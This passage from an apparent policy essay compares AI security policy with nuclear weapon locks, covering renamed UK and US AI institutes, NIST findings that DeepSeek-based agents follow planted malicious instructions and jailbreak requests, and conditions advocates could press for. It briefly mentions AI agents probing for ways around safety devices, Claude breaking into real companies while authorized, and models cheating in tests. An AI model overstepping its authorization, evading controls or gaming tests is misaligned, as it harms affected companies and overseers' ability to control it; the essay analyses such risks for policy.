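Supporters of the national framing have a serious reply, which is that controls on rivals gain time that an appeal to humanity would not. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that a lead of a year or two would give the United States a reasonable margin to make very advanced AI safe, and that a lead of a month or two would not be enough. This argument depends on whether a government that believed it was in a race would slow down when it got ahead. Leicht considers support for securitization "a very reasonable position" and objects mainly to people treating it as inevitable.

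The theory covers little of what happens after the audience agrees. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that the United States, the European Union and China talk about AI threats in similar terms but respond through very different institutions. An institution's work is therefore a better guide than its speeches to what a security label does.

### Two institutes change their names

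Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the same letter, he announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office (Kyle, 2025).

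Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. When the government announced the new name, Ian Hogarth, chair of the renamed government institute, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025).

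In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. It tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to compare American systems with those of adversaries.

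| | Before the 2025 renaming | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough); a joint test with the US institute before a model's release | Grants for alignment research; tests for unauthorized actions by AI agents; research on criminal misuse |
| United States | The same joint test; draft guidelines on misuse | Assessments of Chinese models; research on models that cheat in tests; guidance on incidents with AI agents |

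Britain kept working on misalignment after dropping "safety" from the institute's name. Its Alignment Project, launched in the summer of 2025, funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and has awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

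The project describes this work in terms of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The UK government also presented alignment as a way to build trust in AI and so increase its use. Alignment research fitted both descriptions and kept a sponsor.

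Bias is the clearest example of a risk that an institution dropped when it redefined its purpose, although Kyle said that other programmes in the same department would deal with it.

The American centre turned its attention more visibly to rivals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick summarised the findings as "American AI dominates".

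Those results are useful to anyone choosing a model, whatever the motive for publishing them. Later assessments were also less favorable to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leaders in April 2026. Two months later, another Chinese company released GLM-5.2. NIST found it about as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released in February. GLM-5.2 also appeared potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models with downloadable weights.

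The change of name does not explain this turn. NIST says that the White House's AI Action Plan directed the centre to test Chinese models, and the same administration had ordered the new name. In 2026 the centre changed its name again, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* barely changed and still do not mention misalignment. Even so, the centre helped write the October guidance on agents that break their limits, and published research on models that cheat in tests.

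Money and independence probably matter more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials were to move to the White House.

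NIST's list of publications includes the October guidance and a draft on how to measure the help AI gives people with dangerous tasks, so ABC News goes too far when it also says that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published reports on the safety of certain systems. An advocate who wins a place for accident research inside such an institution still depends on its leaders to fund the work and release the results.

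### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

The government owned every weapon it locked, while private companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips. A president could order a lock installed on a warhead without asking its manufacturer. With AI, the company may control the lock and the government may be the customer, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency that wants to control the whole industry needs a law or the companies' consent.

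Software can also be copied. A lock stays with a stolen warhead, but a thief who copies a model's weights escapes any restrictions the developer's servers imposed. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Chips are more like warheads because each is a physical object in one place, but they give off no radiation that might help inspectors find them.

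Unlike a bomb, an AI agent might look for a way around its safety devices. The 24-bit signal that Bellovin describes has about 16.8 million possible patterns. A fire is extremely unlikely to produce the right one, but a program making 1,000 guesses a second would try them all in under five hours. The nuclear strong link would prevent this because it locks permanently after one wrong pattern.

To prevent accidents with AI agents, engineers may therefore need barriers strong enough to resist a determined opponent. This makes safety and security harder to separate, and it is a reason to involve security agencies, which have more experience of determined opponents than most safety regulators do. But locking out unauthorized users is still not enough, because the agent may itself be authorized, as Claude was when it broke into real companies.

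AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Fifteen years passed between Kennedy's order and a working lock on Minuteman, long enough for several generations of AI chips. A mechanism that arrives late may protect equipment that no longer matters. But quick replacement gives a government repeated chances to correct a bad design, which the owners of old bombs did not have.

Hatz argues that nuclear history is still useful despite such differences, since it can also show what will not work. Ding (2024), also in the review, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals, partly to judge the prospects for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Sharing more complex technology required more trust and technical cooperation, because each side risked revealing secrets. An AI chip is far more complex than a four-digit lock, so offering the chip to a rival after years of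 secret development would probably be harder than offering the lock was.

### Conditions to write into a pitch

Advocates have the most influence before they endorse a mechanism, while its sponsors still want their support. They could ask for the following conditions, preferably in law, because the Pentagon treated one supplier's contractual limits as grounds for excluding that supplier.

1. A separate safety requirement, with its own budget and test. Stevens treats safety, security and use control as three disciplines, and Sandia refused to let one switch serve as both a lock and a safety device. The B61-5 shows that the requirement also needs protection from waivers, so an agency that wants to bypass it should need approval from someone outside its own chain of command.
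2. Coverage of the sponsor. Wiesner gave Kennedy a price for locking American weapons as well as allied ones, and Kennedy chose the broadest option although the committee behind the lock had wanted less. Supporters of the Chip Security Act could ask for a similar estimate covering data centres in the United States.
3. Room for shared keys. Petrie's off-switch allows joint control only if the manufacturer includes other governments' keys before selling the chip. Including them would commit nobody to using them.
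4. Outside inspection. Someone independent of Strategic Air Command could have tried the Minuteman locks without warning and found that they did nothing. For chips, Aarne and Petrie recommend open designs that experts can review, because manufacturers are in a hurry and buyers are poorly equipped to judge security. Inspectors also need employees who can talk to them safely, which the dismissals at OpenAI put in doubt.
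5. Compulsory accident reports. Anthropic's promises after the Fable 5 order did not include reporting accidents like its own break-ins, and the October guidance is voluntary. Ortega (2025), whom Hatz cites, suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. NIST's definition of a control incident would be a good start.
6. An estimate of the added risk before any expansion. Nobody told Kennedy how many more accidents might follow if locks allowed the Army and Air Force to spread their weapons out. The Commerce Department could publish such an estimate before it used location checks to justify selling more chips.
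7. Deadlines for anything postponed. The House committee turned the Chip Security Act's stronger mechanisms from a duty into an option. A promise to add safety features later needs a date and an official who has to act on it.
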